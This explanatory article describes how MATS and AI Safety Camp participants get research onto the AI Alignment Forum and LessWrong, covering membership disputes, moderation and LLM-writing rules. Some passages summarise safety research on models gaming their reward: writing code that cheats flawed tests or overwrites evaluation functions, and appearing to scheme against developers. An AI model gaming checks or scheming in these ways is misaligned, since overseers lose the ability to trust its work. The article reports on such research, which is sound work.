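# How MATS, AI Safety Camp and similar programs publish participants' research on the AI Alignment Forum

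## What is the AI Alignment Forum, and how can a newcomer's work appear on it?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems, especially ones far more capable than today's, act on the goals people intend for them. Some of it is theoretical, such as mathematical work on what it means for a program to have goals. In experimental work, researchers test language models for unwanted behavior, try training methods that might prevent it, or examine the internal computations of neural networks (a subfield called interpretability).

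The AI Alignment Forum is a website for publishing and discussing AI alignment research, where only approved members can post without review. Its developers announced a beta version on 10 July 2018 and officially launched the site on 29 October, according to the *AI Alignment Forum* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the Forum, wrote in a December 2025 appeal for donations that in 2017 an outsider needed more than 200 hours to get into alignment from public material, if it was possible at all, because the ideas depended on personal conversations with a few core researchers. In the Forum's 2018 launch FAQ, the developers wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that an online forum allowed much faster peer review. They wanted established researchers to have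 a place for high-level discussion and newcomers to be able to learn, take part and get noticed.

They tried to reconcile the two aims by tying the Forum to LessWrong, an open discussion site. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 for readers of his essays on rationality, and AI has since become one of its main subjects, as the lead moderator explains in the site's guide for new users (2023). The two sites share their code, database and user accounts. Everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, but the Forum shows only a selection of LessWrong's posts. Readers vote posts up or down, and the Forum counts the resulting score, called karma, separately from LessWrong.

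MATS is a mentored research program that began in late 2021 as SERI MATS, the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. MATS now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security. Scholars, whom MATS now calls fellows, work for ten to twelve weeks under a mentor, an experienced researcher who proposes or approves the project. Some then continue for six months or more in a funded extension phase. MATS reported in 2026 that it had supported more than 500 researchers. It planned for 120 scholars and 100 mentors in its Summer 2026 cohort.

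AI Safety Camp is a part-time, mostly online program in which participants work in teams. Its eleventh edition, scheduled for January to April 2026, lasted three months. Project leads, who have some research experience, propose the projects. According to AI Safety Camp, each lead chooses a team from the applicants and guides its work.

### Three routes onto the Forum

The Forum's published rules include no separate channel for MATS or AI Safety Camp. A participant's post can appear there in the same ways as anyone else's: a Forum member publishes it, a member or administrator promotes it from LessWrong, or the author submits it for review.

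Members have the simplest route, since their posts appear on both sites as soon as they publish them. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, from August 2021, puts their number at about 50 to 100 and describes them as researchers at organizations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their collaborators. The 2018 launch FAQ gives the same range for members, and also gives "50-100" as the number of people working in the entire field. The AI Alignment Forum's About page still carried the 2021 text in November 2026. The official estimate is a poor guide to the membership today, because it hasn't changed in eight years and the field has grown.

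Membership of the Forum is hard to get, and even doing very good work in a professional alignment job is not enough. The administrators expect to offer membership only after several existing members have become excited about a person's research. They recommend writing a lot of good alignment material on LessWrong until members regularly promote it. One reason for this caution is that every member can promote other people's work. Another dates from the Forum's founding, which an administrator described in the comments on *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), an applicant's public complaint. Almost all the researchers the team had consulted, the administrator recalled, did not want to join an open online forum, because they expected low quality. Restricted membership was nearly all of the site's value to them. But the same administrator noted that most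 people with posts on the Forum are not members, so a newcomer's work can appear there without membership.

Many of those people got there by promotion. An author publishes on LessWrong, and a Forum member or administrator who thinks the post is a good fit makes it appear on the Forum too. The author keeps full ownership of the post and can answer comments on it on the Forum. In 2018 a developer said that an author with any promoted content could also start earning Forum karma and voting there.

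Whether a post is promoted depends on who happens to read it. In the 2021 discussion, one member said they had occasionally promoted comments but never another person's post, and had not thought of curation as something members did. The administrator confirmed that a few users did almost all of it. In early 2021, authors could also request promotion. The administrator advised them to post on LessWrong and, if nothing had happened after a day, to ask through the site's chat button, where they would get an answer within 24 hours. Hardly anyone knew about this option, and the team received only one or two such requests a month, though the administrator thought it could handle ten times as many.

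Since August 2021 non-members have also been able to submit directly on the Forum. The AI Alignment Forum displays a notice to them that sets out the procedure:

1. The post or comment enters a review queue.
2. Within three days the administrators decide whether to accept it for the Forum.
3. If they reject it, the author receives an explanation of at least one sentence.
4. In the meantime, and whatever the decision, the text is on LessWrong, where anyone can discuss it and the author can edit it.

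The administrators use the discussion on LessWrong to judge whether a post belongs on the Forum. If several Forum members are already debating it there, it probably does. A rejected post stays on LessWrong and keeps its readers there, unlike a manuscript rejected by a journal, which stays unread.

Posts by newcomers, the people this route was meant to help, may not appear immediately as promised. By 2023 LessWrong's moderators were checking every new user's first post or comment before it went live, and they held newcomers who wrote about AI to a particularly high standard. A scholar who has never posted before will probably have to pass that check first. It is also uncertain whether the administrators still keep to three days. Lightcone Infrastructure reported that the volume of new content on LessWrong more than tripled during 2025 and that moderation work rose drastically with it, but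 gave no figures for the Forum's queue.

The FAQ's rule of thumb is that administrators welcome any thought a researcher would raise with a colleague in the lab or at a workshop. The FAQ also includes a survey in which 34 beta users rated how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of everything they see). New theoretical research averaged 4.4 and new machine-learning research 4.2. Distillations, which try to explain or summarize existing research more clearly, averaged 3.7, slightly below the level for one every week or two. The sample is small and dates from 2018, but it suggests that early users wanted to read distillations, which a beginner can write.

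### What the routes mean for a scholar

Getting work onto the Forum is easiest for a scholar whose mentor is a member. The mentor can publish the work from their own account as a co-author, or the scholar can publish it on LessWrong and the mentor can promote it to the Forum. In 2021, the second route avoided two problems. Co-authors could not edit a post, and co-authors who weren't members could not reply to comments on it, though the main author always could, member or not. The administrator promised to fix the reply bug within the week.

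MATS recruits mentors from the kinds of organizations that supplied the Forum's first members, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so many scholars have presumably had this advantage. But having a MATS mentor does not guarantee it. The 100 mentors planned for summer 2026 alone equal the upper end of the Forum's stated membership, so many mentors must not be members unless the Forum has grown well beyond that figure.

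An AI Safety Camp team is less likely to have a Forum member to help it, because a project lead needs only some research experience, far less than membership requires. The organizers have had some kind of access, since their call for project leads for the January to April 2024 edition appeared on the Forum. But a team whose lead is not a member has to hope that a member notices its LessWrong post, ask an administrator, or use the queue. The queue had been open for four months when the first MATS posts appeared in December 2021, and it predates the surge of AI posts on LessWrong in 2022. Newcomers from both programs in those years therefore had a formal way to get their work onto the Forum, which earlier newcomers had lacked.

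### The dispute over membership standards

That formal route came out of an argument. The 2021 complaint came from a doctoral student in interpretability who had begun a long review of the field's papers in August 2020 with Owen Shen, a Forum member. The student applied for membership twice in 2020 and got no reply. In December Shen asked a moderator, who suggested posting the review on LessWrong so it could be promoted later. The two declined because they could use Shen's account. A third application also went unanswered. The student learned only in April 2021, a week before the review came out, that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong first. After publication the moderators again declined to admit the student. The complaint is undated but followed these events by a few weeks, so it was made around May 2021.

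The student complained that three applications had received no reply except through a personal contact, which put anyone without such a contact at a disadvantage, and that the process for becoming a member was not clearly explained anywhere. A broader objection was that academics who wanted to discuss AI safety would find it strange to have to go through LessWrong, a site about rationality, and that the association might damage the field's reputation.

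The administrator apologized and acknowledged that the process was confusing. The team did not reply to applications as a matter of course, but consulted them when it occasionally sent out rounds of invitations. Shen's messages were missed because they went to a busy colleague through a private chat service instead of through the site's chat button. The administrator still said that the student did not yet meet the bar and would need further relevant papers or very good references, but admitted that the team might have a blind spot for interpretability research and might regret the decision.

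Much of the exchange was about what makes a forum closed. The student considered academic conferences open because anyone can submit a paper and, if it is accepted, join the discussion, and had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get the review onto the Forum. The administrator instead compared Forum membership to sitting on a conference's program committee, which is at least as hard to get onto, and pointed out that anyone could post on LessWrong and have other researchers reply the same day. Both descriptions were accurate, but the LessWrong route helped only people who knew that a post there counted as a submission to the Forum, and the Forum did little to publicize this. One regular Forum user wrote in the same thread that they had not known that comments were regularly promoted from LessWrong.

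The student asked for a way to request promotion and to learn the reason for a refusal. The administrator resisted at first, saying that feedback on every item would take two or three people working full time, and that people who had spent dozens of hours on a post would resent a rejection at the end. The student answered that a one-sentence reason could hardly anger people more than no reason. Later in the thread, the administrator drafted a trial in which non-members would get a submit button, a decision within three business days, and a short explanation for each rejection. Every submission would appear on LessWrong immediately. The plan went into the August 2021 FAQ nearly unchanged.

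The change resolved almost all of the student's complaint about submissions. Anyone could now submit a post to the administrators without knowing a member, and could expect an answer with a reason. The FAQ also stated openly that members act as curators and that professional work in the field is not enough, neither of which the student had found in the application form. The change did much less about membership. The student had asked for an acceptance rate or examples of a sufficient track record, and the FAQ has neither. Administrators still invited members at their discretion, and LessWrong remained the recommended way to earn an invitation.

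Complaints continued. In *Issue with AI alignment*, from August 2023, another would-be contributor described writing through the chat widget, exchanging direct messages with a moderator until the replies stopped, emailing the team without an answer and finally commenting in an open thread. The administrators had recommended the chat widget and the team's email address in 2021, but neither led to a decision for this person. This is one frustrated person's account, and it does not establish that the moderators misjudged the work.

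## What have the programs published there, and in what form?

MATS began by having newcomers explain other people's research. In a six-week trial in late 2021, all the participants worked under Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher known for his work on deceptive AI systems. Hubinger picked earlier pieces, most of them Forum posts, and each participant wrote a distillation that explained one and expanded on it. The organizers planned to publish 10 to 15 of these distillations between 7 and 17 December, a couple a day, as one linked sequence on LessWrong and the Forum.

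Five posts from those days appear on LessWrong's *MATS Program* tag page. Ryan Kidd, who later helped run MATS, introduced the problem of "inaccessible information", things an AI system may know but humans can't easily check. Callum McDougall reviewed the evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that very different minds would arrive at the same high-level concepts. LessWrong estimates that Kidd's post takes 8 minutes to read and the longest of the five takes 42, so some participants wrote far more than a summary.

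Scholars kept writing distillations in 2022, and some reached a large audience. Magdalena Wache's *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures* (December 2022) uses diagrams to explain a mathematical theory for inferring the order of events from data. It had 189 points on LessWrong by July 2026.

### Exploratory results and long reports

By early 2023 scholars were also posting their own experiments, sometimes before they could explain the results. In February 2023 Cooper and Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that certain strings of text made OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 language models malfunction. The strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", were tokens, the chunks in which a language model processes text. Some led GPT-3 to insult the user, and many made its answers vary at a setting where the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

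The two scholars described the failure without fully explaining its cause. They posted technical details and newer findings the next day, and three weeks later another writer proposed a mechanism for GPT-2 in a post under the same tag. Journal editors would probably have wanted the explanation first. MATS now lists the original post among its research publications, with 18 citations.

The maze project of the same spring produced a much longer report. Alex Turner, a MATS mentor who posts as TurnTrout, worked with several scholars on a small neural network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes toward a piece of cheese. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network for a paper that grew out of an AI Safety Camp project. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere after training, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went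 toward the corner.

The team tried to predict which route the mouse would take in mazes where it had to choose between the two. They fitted a statistical model to 8,000 of these mazes. Using four features, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, the model predicted the outcome correctly in 83.3% of unseen mazes. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 69.1% of the time.

They also measured how the network's internal activity differed with and without cheese in the maze. When they subtracted that difference about halfway through the network's computation, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. By changing a few internal values, they could sometimes send it to other places. In the comments, one author roughly estimated a success rate of 50% for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom right.

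*Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023) collects the work in a sequence of four posts. In the first, the team asked readers to record their predictions before seeing any results. In the last, the team responded to a commenter who had warned that some of the four features were correlated, which can make even the direction of their estimated effects misleading. After further checks, the team concluded that three of the features held up and the fourth was probably a statistical artifact.

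Seven months after the main post, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) followed it with a conventional paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, which they submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They identified eleven channels in the network that track the cheese's location and showed that changing them gives partial control over the mouse.

### Posts that accompany papers

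By 2025 a prominent MATS post was often the public version of a paper. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied how to make a language model lose dangerous knowledge. Existing unlearning methods mostly hide the knowledge, and a little further training brings it back. The team applied unlearning to a model, then trained a new model from scratch on its outputs, a technique called distillation. The new model learned the wanted abilities, and retraining it to recover the unwanted ones was much harder. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, and MATS lists five of its nine authors as MATS scholars.

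Training a new model from scratch takes a lot of computing power, so the team also tested a less demanding variant, called UNDO, which partly scrambles the old model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. In the comments on *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one researcher called the UNDO results underwhelming, because reaching even 50% robustness took about 30% of the computing power needed to train from scratch. An author replied that the percentages were not firm and that AI companies probably had faster ways to distill. The critic later conceded that an UNDO run using little computing power could be a useful test before a full one. In November 2025 Bruce Lee, the first author, added a personal post for AI safety readers, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, on what he thought the paper meant for unlearning.

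In October 2025 Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and colleagues posted *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*. They wanted to stop language models from learning to exploit flaws in the way developers score their answers. Their method has two steps:

1. The model answers a prompt that discourages the bad behavior, for example by telling it to write a general solution to a coding problem.
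2. The researchers train the model on that answer as if it had answered a prompt that permits the behavior, such as one telling it to do anything to pass the tests.

In one experiment, the model was given three tests for each coding problem, one of which was always wrong, and was rewarded for every test it passed. Ordinary training made it write more code that cheated to pass the wrong test, and recontextualization counteracted this.

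After publishing the post, the authors added a note that in another experiment, on deception, part of the benefit came from a side effect of their training setup, and that randomly chosen prompts worked about as well. They referred readers to the paper for updated experiments. The abstract of the version that ICML, a third major machine-learning conference, accepted for 2026 leaves out the deception experiment and includes a new one, on models that overwrite the functions meant to evaluate them. The paper is therefore a better source than the post for the team's considered results.

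Scholars have continued to post in 2026. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, posted on LessWrong in March, argues that a model that seems to scheme against its developers in experiments may instead be giving the researchers what they appear to want. The team presented the finding at the MATS symposium that month and posted an update in June.

### Where readers discuss the posts

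The table compares karma and comments on the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong for the four main examples. LessWrong's comment counts include the Forum's. The Forum figures come from its *MATS Program* page in early November 2025, and the LessWrong figures are from July 2026.

| Post | LessWrong karma | LessWrong comments | Forum karma | Forum comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SolidGoldMagikarp* | 679 | 208 | 138 | 17 |
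| Maze-solving network (main post) | 336 | 28 | 140 | 23 |
| *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* | 239 | 43 | 87 | 22 |
| *Recontextualization* | 145 | 15 | 46 | 0 |

The two 2023 posts have almost the same Forum karma, but very different discussions. *SolidGoldMagikarp* drew many comments on LessWrong, and only 8% of its comments were on the Forum. The maze post drew far fewer comments, and most of them were on the Forum. *Recontextualization*'s Forum count of zero means little because the post was only three weeks old at the time. Across the first 15 posts on the Forum's tag page, about a quarter of the comments (122 of 486) were on the Forum, so an author who reads only the Forum would miss most of the responses.

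### How many posts there are

The Forum's MATS tag held 134 posts in early November 2025. LessWrong's July 2026 list of posts with the tag has 262 dated up to early November 2025, so about half of the tagged posts had appeared on the Forum by then. The LessWrong list has 6 posts from 2021, 64 from 2022, 79 from 2023, 62 from 2024, 60 from 2025, and 65 from 2026 up to late July.

These are rough measures of research output. The tag also covers calls for applications, job advertisements and advice, and at least eight of the 65 posts from 2026 are about programs or careers. Ashe Vazquez Nuñez wrote another eleven of the 65, including the highest-scoring post under the tag, an essay on Go players and AI with 737 points. The tag also seems to be missing from some work, since only five posts from the December 2021 sequence period carry it, although the organizers had planned at least ten.

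### What scholars reported about their publications

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, about their careers and publications. It received 72 responses, a 46% response rate. Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since the program. LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication, at 45%. The survey summary has no separate figure for the Forum.

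MATS also reported that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Since only 68% had published anything, the 78% is presumably a share of those who had. That would be about 38 people, or a little over half of all respondents. MATS did not separate "possibly", which is a weak answer, from "probably". Another 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

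About 85 alumni did not answer. If none of them had published, the share with a publication would fall from 68% to about 31%. That assumption is extreme, but alumni who had published may well have been more willing to reply.

One respondent planned to build on other people's work, and did not want to just post the result on the site, "get some LW upvotes" and then see it forgotten.

Scholars who stayed for the extension had more time to turn their work into papers. MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants for the four-month extension from April to July 2024. Several said they first produced work they could show to others during the extension, because ten weeks had only been enough to start a project. The submission deadlines for NeurIPS and an ICML workshop on interpretability also fell in this period.

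According to MATS, about 75% of the extension scholars published their results as a paper, a post on LessWrong or the Forum, or code. MATS's report on the phase is inconsistent about how many had a paper accepted. According to its summary, 57% of those who published had a paper accepted at a conference, which would be 43% of all the scholars, or about 15 of the 36. But according to the main text, 57% of all the scholars, or about 20, published a peer-reviewed paper.

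Neither figure is very reliable, because only 16 of the 36 scholars answered the survey at the end of the phase and 18 answered the follow-up five months later. By either figure, a large share of those who replied had done more than write a forum post.

### From posts to papers

MATS now advertises its papers to applicants. In the call for applications to the Summer 2026 program, Eric Dhan of MATS wrote that the program had supported more than 450 researchers, and that participants had coauthored more than 150 papers, with over 7,800 citations. That is about one paper for every three participants, although several often share a paper, as five did on the unlearning project.

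The LessWrong list shows the same change. None of the 64 posts from 2022 links directly to a research paper or has "paper" in its title. At least 15 later posts do, not counting posts like *Recontextualization*, where the paper came afterward.

But papers have not replaced posts. The number of tagged posts stayed between 60 and 79 a year from 2022 to 2025, and 2026 is on course to exceed that. Meanwhile, the program grew from an average of about 39 people in each of the first four cohorts, judging by the survey's response rate, to 87 in the Winter 2026 cohort. The typical scholar may therefore post less than before, and a post is now more likely to announce or explain a paper.

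Scholars also present their work in person. MATS (2026) reported that all 87 Winter 2026 scholars contributed to a poster session on 28 March, which had 54 posters in six categories. The largest category was interpretability, with 17 posters. Another eight posters covered governance and strategy, which often fall outside the Forum's technical focus.

### AI Safety Camp's wider mix

AI Safety Camp keeps a public spreadsheet of what its teams have produced. It has 84 entries for the first nine editions, of which 58 are labeled blog posts, 15 papers and 11 software. A few are placeholders for unfinished work, and one paper appears twice. Six of the blog posts link to the Forum and 36 to LessWrong. Some of the 36 may also be on the Forum, so the total there could be higher than six.

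One of the six links leads to a whole sequence, *Understanding Goal Directedness*, by Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Michele Campolo. They met in a four-person team at the camp's fourth edition and continued working together after it ended. The sequence examines what it means for a system to pursue a goal and how to tell whether it does. According to the spreadsheet, Shimi was already working on the topic and, in the opinion of Remmelt Ellen, one of the organizers, would probably have written about as much without the camp.

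The organizers have also published on the teams' behalf. In June 2021 Ellen posted *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, in which the six teams of the fifth edition summarized their projects. The post appeared on both sites, so even teams that had not finished their own posts had a short account of their work on the Forum.

The tenth edition, from January to April 2025, had more than 25 projects, and many were never likely to lead to a Forum post. One team handed out flyers in San Francisco and made short videos about the risks AI companies were taking. Another developed a course on legal liability for AI. One technical team found that GPT-2 relies heavily on punctuation marks when it processes text, and submitted a paper on this to a conference. Another compared ways to keep an AI system from pursuing an imperfect goal too hard.

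Some teams posted their research on LessWrong, but to a small audience. On LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp* tag page in December 2025, an interim report on networks that predict numerical data had 8 points, and a study of errors in an interpretability method, a 38-minute read, had 12. The organizers' 2024 funding appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, had 198 points, the second-highest score under the tag.

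## Did the programs cause the growth in posts by newcomers, and how did the sites respond?

The programs contributed to the growth, but they were probably not its main cause. Posts about AI on LessWrong multiplied from around April 2022, a few months after the first MATS posts, while most other topics stayed level. A member of the LessWrong team described the change that October in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022). During 2021, none of the site's six core topics, which include AI and rationality, accounted for more than 30% of posts. By autumn 2022, the front page was often almost entirely about AI.

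The team member suggested several causes. In April, Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, a very pessimistic essay about humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI. He published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a long list of reasons for that pessimism, a little later. Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 also came out in April. Around the same time, recruitment projects such as SERI MATS and Refine, an incubator for people with new theoretical approaches to alignment, began bringing in full-time researchers.

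### How much the programs explain

The explanation was one person's impression, and the data behind it can't separate the causes. The team counted posts by topic, not by author, so the count doesn't distinguish newcomers' posts from those of senior researchers. It also leaves out posts with negative karma, which probably include many of the weakest posts by newcomers. When the team raised the karma threshold, AI posts made up an even larger share, so the growth did not consist mainly of posts that readers disliked.

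The programs' direct effect seems to have been modest, judging by the number of MATS posts. Posts under LessWrong's MATS tag increased tenfold from 2021 to 2022, but only to about five a month, too few to fill a front page. Some scholars' work lacks the tag, and other programs added posts of their own, but the total would have to be several times larger to change this conclusion.

The essays and the new models also fit the timing better, because they appeared just as the numbers jumped, while a training program adds authors more gradually. One commenter on the October post blamed the jump on the effective altruism movement, which had built "large funnels" for new AI safety researchers, and recalled hearing at its conferences in February and March that LessWrong was the place for AI topics. The commenter first thought the jump had come in March, before Yudkowsky's April essay, but corrected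 the comment after noticing that they had misread the graph.

Recruitment may still have had an indirect effect that the tag doesn't capture, if people who never took part in a program posted in the hope of joining one or getting hired. Another commenter noted that people were encouraged to post on LessWrong to get noticed and find an alignment job or team. The Forum's administrators gave similar advice to anyone who wanted to become a member.

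The evidence is clearer for later years. The number of MATS-tagged posts hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, so scholars' own posts cannot be the reason new content on LessWrong more than tripled during 2025.

### The complaint about missing citations

The most detailed complaint about the AI posts came from a reader who had almost stopped reading them. There were too many to read, and on a quick skim most seemed to cover something the reader had already thought about. Most LessWrong posts, unlike academic papers, did not cite related work, so the reader could not tell whether an author was adding something new to a known idea, trying to explain it better, or unknowingly rediscovering it. As a result, the reader would "normally just bounce off" a post.

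The reader wanted a stronger norm that posts about AI should cite what they build on and explain what is new, so that there would be fewer and better posts and it would be easier to choose among them. Other commenters suggested software that would search for related papers while an author was typing, or use GPT-3 to find earlier LessWrong posts on the same subject. One commenter had long considered a standard format for alignment posts, like the fixed sections of a scientific paper, but worried that it might constrain writers without improving the posts.

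The complaint applies less to some of the programs' output. Readers of a distillation, for example, know that it explains an earlier piece. A mentor who knows the literature can also tell a scholar that an idea is old before the scholar spends weeks on it, while a newcomer working alone may not find out until after posting.

### Filters and introductory material

The team first tried to change what visitors saw, without restricting what people could post. It worried that the increase in AI posts might drive away people with other interests, and the team member thought that alignment research itself benefited from LessWrong's culture of careful reasoning. One reader with no technical background found the discussion of AI so distressing that they had considered blocking the site.

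By October 2022 the team had rewritten the site's About page and assembled a selection of its founding essays that a newcomer could read in a weekend. The full collection has about 400 posts. The team had also started rotating older series of posts through the front page and recommending archived posts on rationality and world modeling.

Readers could already move a topic's posts up or down the front page by adding karma to the topic or subtracting it. One commenter had set AI to minus 25 and rationality to plus 25. In January 2023 the team began promoting rationality and world modeling by default. However, the filters depended on correct tags. Another reader had hidden AI completely but still saw untagged AI posts, and tagged them by hand.

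Several people asked why the team didn't move all the AI posts to the Alignment Forum. The team member answered that the Forum was meant only for especially good work. It also gave researchers a page they could link to professionally without explaining the unrelated and sometimes odd topics on LessWrong. Besides, many LessWrong users would still be thinking about AI even if the posts were moved. LessWrong therefore absorbed most of the growth.

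### Stricter moderation in 2023

In April 2023 the LessWrong moderator Raemon announced tighter rules for new users in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. The team had noticed more sign-ups and worse submissions, and the site's traffic had doubled in a year. Many of the new users were interested in AI but not in the site's standards of discussion. The moderators linked part of the influx to Yudkowsky's article in *Time* magazine, after which a number of people who had not come through a training program joined to call the community a doomsday cult.

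Moderators would begin checking newcomers' comments within a day or two, and users would need somewhere between 1 and 10 karma points before they could vote. Raemon also proposed limiting new users to one comment a day and one post a week until readers had upvoted their contributions. One commenter suggested first testing any such limit on past data, to check that it would almost never have blocked a comment by someone who had joined in the previous three or four years and become a good contributor.

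The moderators compared a first post to a university admissions essay. They wanted authors to state the main point in about three sentences, and were stricter about AI posts because there were so many. They advised anyone whose AI post didn't meet the standard to read background material for about 16 hours, spend four more on one small question, and then write up the result.

A draft explanation for rejected authors partly reflected the citation norm the reader had asked for in 2022. The first reason it listed for rejection was failing to acknowledge or build on well-known arguments. One commenter objected that a person with a new and good argument shouldn't have to discuss the old ones. Another asked how authors could know their argument was new if they had not read the standard ones.

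A critic with an academic background found the policy hypocritical. The critic wrote that people on LessWrong complained that academics ignored them for lacking credentials, but were now setting up their own barrier, which would deter newcomers with useful knowledge from other fields. The reply was that a community can explain the basics to a few newcomers, but not to so many that they threaten to outnumber its members.

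The moderators also promised to make their decisions visible and planned a public section for rejected posts and comments, with some indication of the reasons. LessWrong's *LW Moderation* page shows that they later built it.

### Talk of closing the Forum

Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, and one reader thought it strange that the stricter rules might require someone to read LessWrong's founding essays before posting on the Forum about the inner workings of neural networks. A member of the team that runs both sites replied that the Forum had never been intended as the central place for all alignment discussion, and that almost everyone in the field had read those essays when it started. Now that the field was much larger, the team member rather wished that alignment researchers had another forum. The team member expected changes within months, perhaps a new name,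 a broader and more independent forum, or "just shutting down the AI Alignment Forum completely".

Some readers wanted a place between the two sites. One was frustrated that decent alignment posts got lost on LessWrong but couldn't be posted on the Forum. In the comments on *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, another suggested splitting the Forum into two sections. The first would keep the Forum's existing standard, and the second, clearly labeled and lower on the page, would use LessWrong's standard. People trying to enter the field could then publish on a more professional-looking site. That would have helped program participants without a well-connected mentor more than any of the changes the team made.

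As of May 2026, the team had not closed or renamed the AI Alignment Forum. One likely reason is a lack of staff. In another discussion about separating the sites, a team member said that sharing code and data saved a lot of engineering and moderation work, and that a more ambitious Forum would need its own small team.

### Posts written with language models

Since 2025, many newcomers have submitted text written by a chatbot. Raemon wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that around the middle of that year, 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an emergent, self-aware process they believed they had discovered while talking to a language model. A colleague counted an average closer to eight a day, up from less than one.

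Chatbots probably sent some of these people to the sites, independently of MATS or AI Safety Camp. In a small, informal test, a reader spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish such a post. All of them suggested LessWrong, and ChatGPT also recommended the Alignment Forum.

By early 2026 there were fewer posts of that kind and more that resembled alignment research. Typically, the author had no background in machine learning and had spent months working with ChatGPT on experiments on a model's internal workings. Raemon found that these posts sounded plausible at first but usually did not explain why the experiment should be interesting. The moderators couldn't agree on whether the work in a couple of them was legitimate.

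In a later exchange, a moderator guessed that many of these authors were sincere and had really run their code. But they often judged the results badly. They altered the model's internals, asked it a few simple questions in English, and read meaning into answers that had none. They also tended to come to the site only after finishing the work, when they asked a chatbot where to post it.

Most of these authors have no mentor, which is the main difference between them and program participants. A MATS mentor, or a capable project lead at AI Safety Camp, can point out a meaningless test in the first week. Scholars use language models too, so AI-written text does not distinguish the two groups. One reader asked Raemon why the site should want a post by a junior MATS scholar who had relied heavily on AI, but not a similar post by an outsider.

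Another commenter answered that LessWrong had accepted weaker work from students because they learned from the feedback. If AI-written posts could reach the same standard, the commenter argued, the site would fill up with work by people who gained nothing from comments. The commenter suggested raising the standard for ordinary posts and creating a separate channel with lower standards for students.

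The team instead made rules about the text. Under the first version, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, from early 2025, authors who used AI to help them write were expected to spend at least one minute on every 50 words. They also had to verify everything and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. In March 2026, the team admitted in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that moderators had enforced this last condition, which amounted to a ban, fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones.

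The March 2026 rules require authors to put AI-written text in a labeled block that names the model. They apply to text that

- a language model wrote entirely,
- a person wrote and a model then substantially revised, or
- a model wrote and a person then edited.

Text that a model has only lightly edited does not need a label, and neither does code. Authors may also use a model to find facts or develop arguments, provided they write the text themselves. Software checks unlabeled text for AI writing and automatically rejects posts that score too high, now including those by established users. Labeling does not help newcomers much, because moderators are unlikely to approve a first post that is mostly AI-written. The rules presumably cover non-members' submissions to the Forum too, since these also go up on LessWrong.

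The team mainly argued that readers want to know what an author believes. If someone questions a confident claim, the author should not have to admit that a model wrote it and that they aren't so sure. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and MATS mentor, objected that the rules seemed to cover several of his popular posts, which he had dictated and then had a model edit. The moderators replied that those posts were fine and scored zero on their detector.

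Another critic feared that the label would put readers off good research by outsiders who had largely automated their work. A moderator answered that a human expert could check such a result with little extra effort, and then either write it up or vouch for it. Most of the outsiders have nobody to ask for this, unlike scholars, who can ask their mentors.

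## Is the work good, and does mentorship make it better?

The evidence on the quality of the programs' research is mostly indirect, consisting of ratings by scholars, forecasts by mentors, and counts of papers and careers. Critics have had little other evidence, and much of the debate has therefore been about how the programs select and train participants.

### Dilution and deference

By 2023, critics of AI safety recruitment were arguing that the field was growing too fast. Some thought programs were training more people than anyone could employ, or were drawing talent into work that makes AI more capable. Others worried about the field's standards of reasoning, because newcomers might fill it with naive views or adopt senior researchers' views without judging them independently.

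Ryan Kidd replied for MATS that these concerns were real and important. Kidd first pointed to how MATS selected its scholars. The median scholar was a master's or doctoral student in a technical subject, only 10% were undergraduates, and applicants had to know as much as someone who had completed an introductory AI safety course. Staff other than the mentor also gave scholars one-to-one research help. The curriculum covered how to review literature, form testable hypotheses, and work out which danger from AI a project was meant to reduce.

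To discourage deference, MATS told scholars to "download but don't defer", meaning to learn how a mentor thinks without necessarily accepting the mentor's conclusions. One month into the in-person phase, each scholar had to write a research plan that justified the project. MATS also invited seminar speakers with opposing views and tried to house scholars with people who had other mentors. Several scholars switched mentors when their interests diverged.

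Kidd described precautions but not their results, and at least one incentive works against them. Mentors help decide who continues after the main program, and MATS acknowledged in its report on the Winter 2023–24 program that this can make scholars reluctant to tell mentors about problems. It could also make scholars reluctant to disagree with them. In the 2024 alumni survey, one respondent told MATS that the most valuable part had been "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", which could describe either learning or deference.

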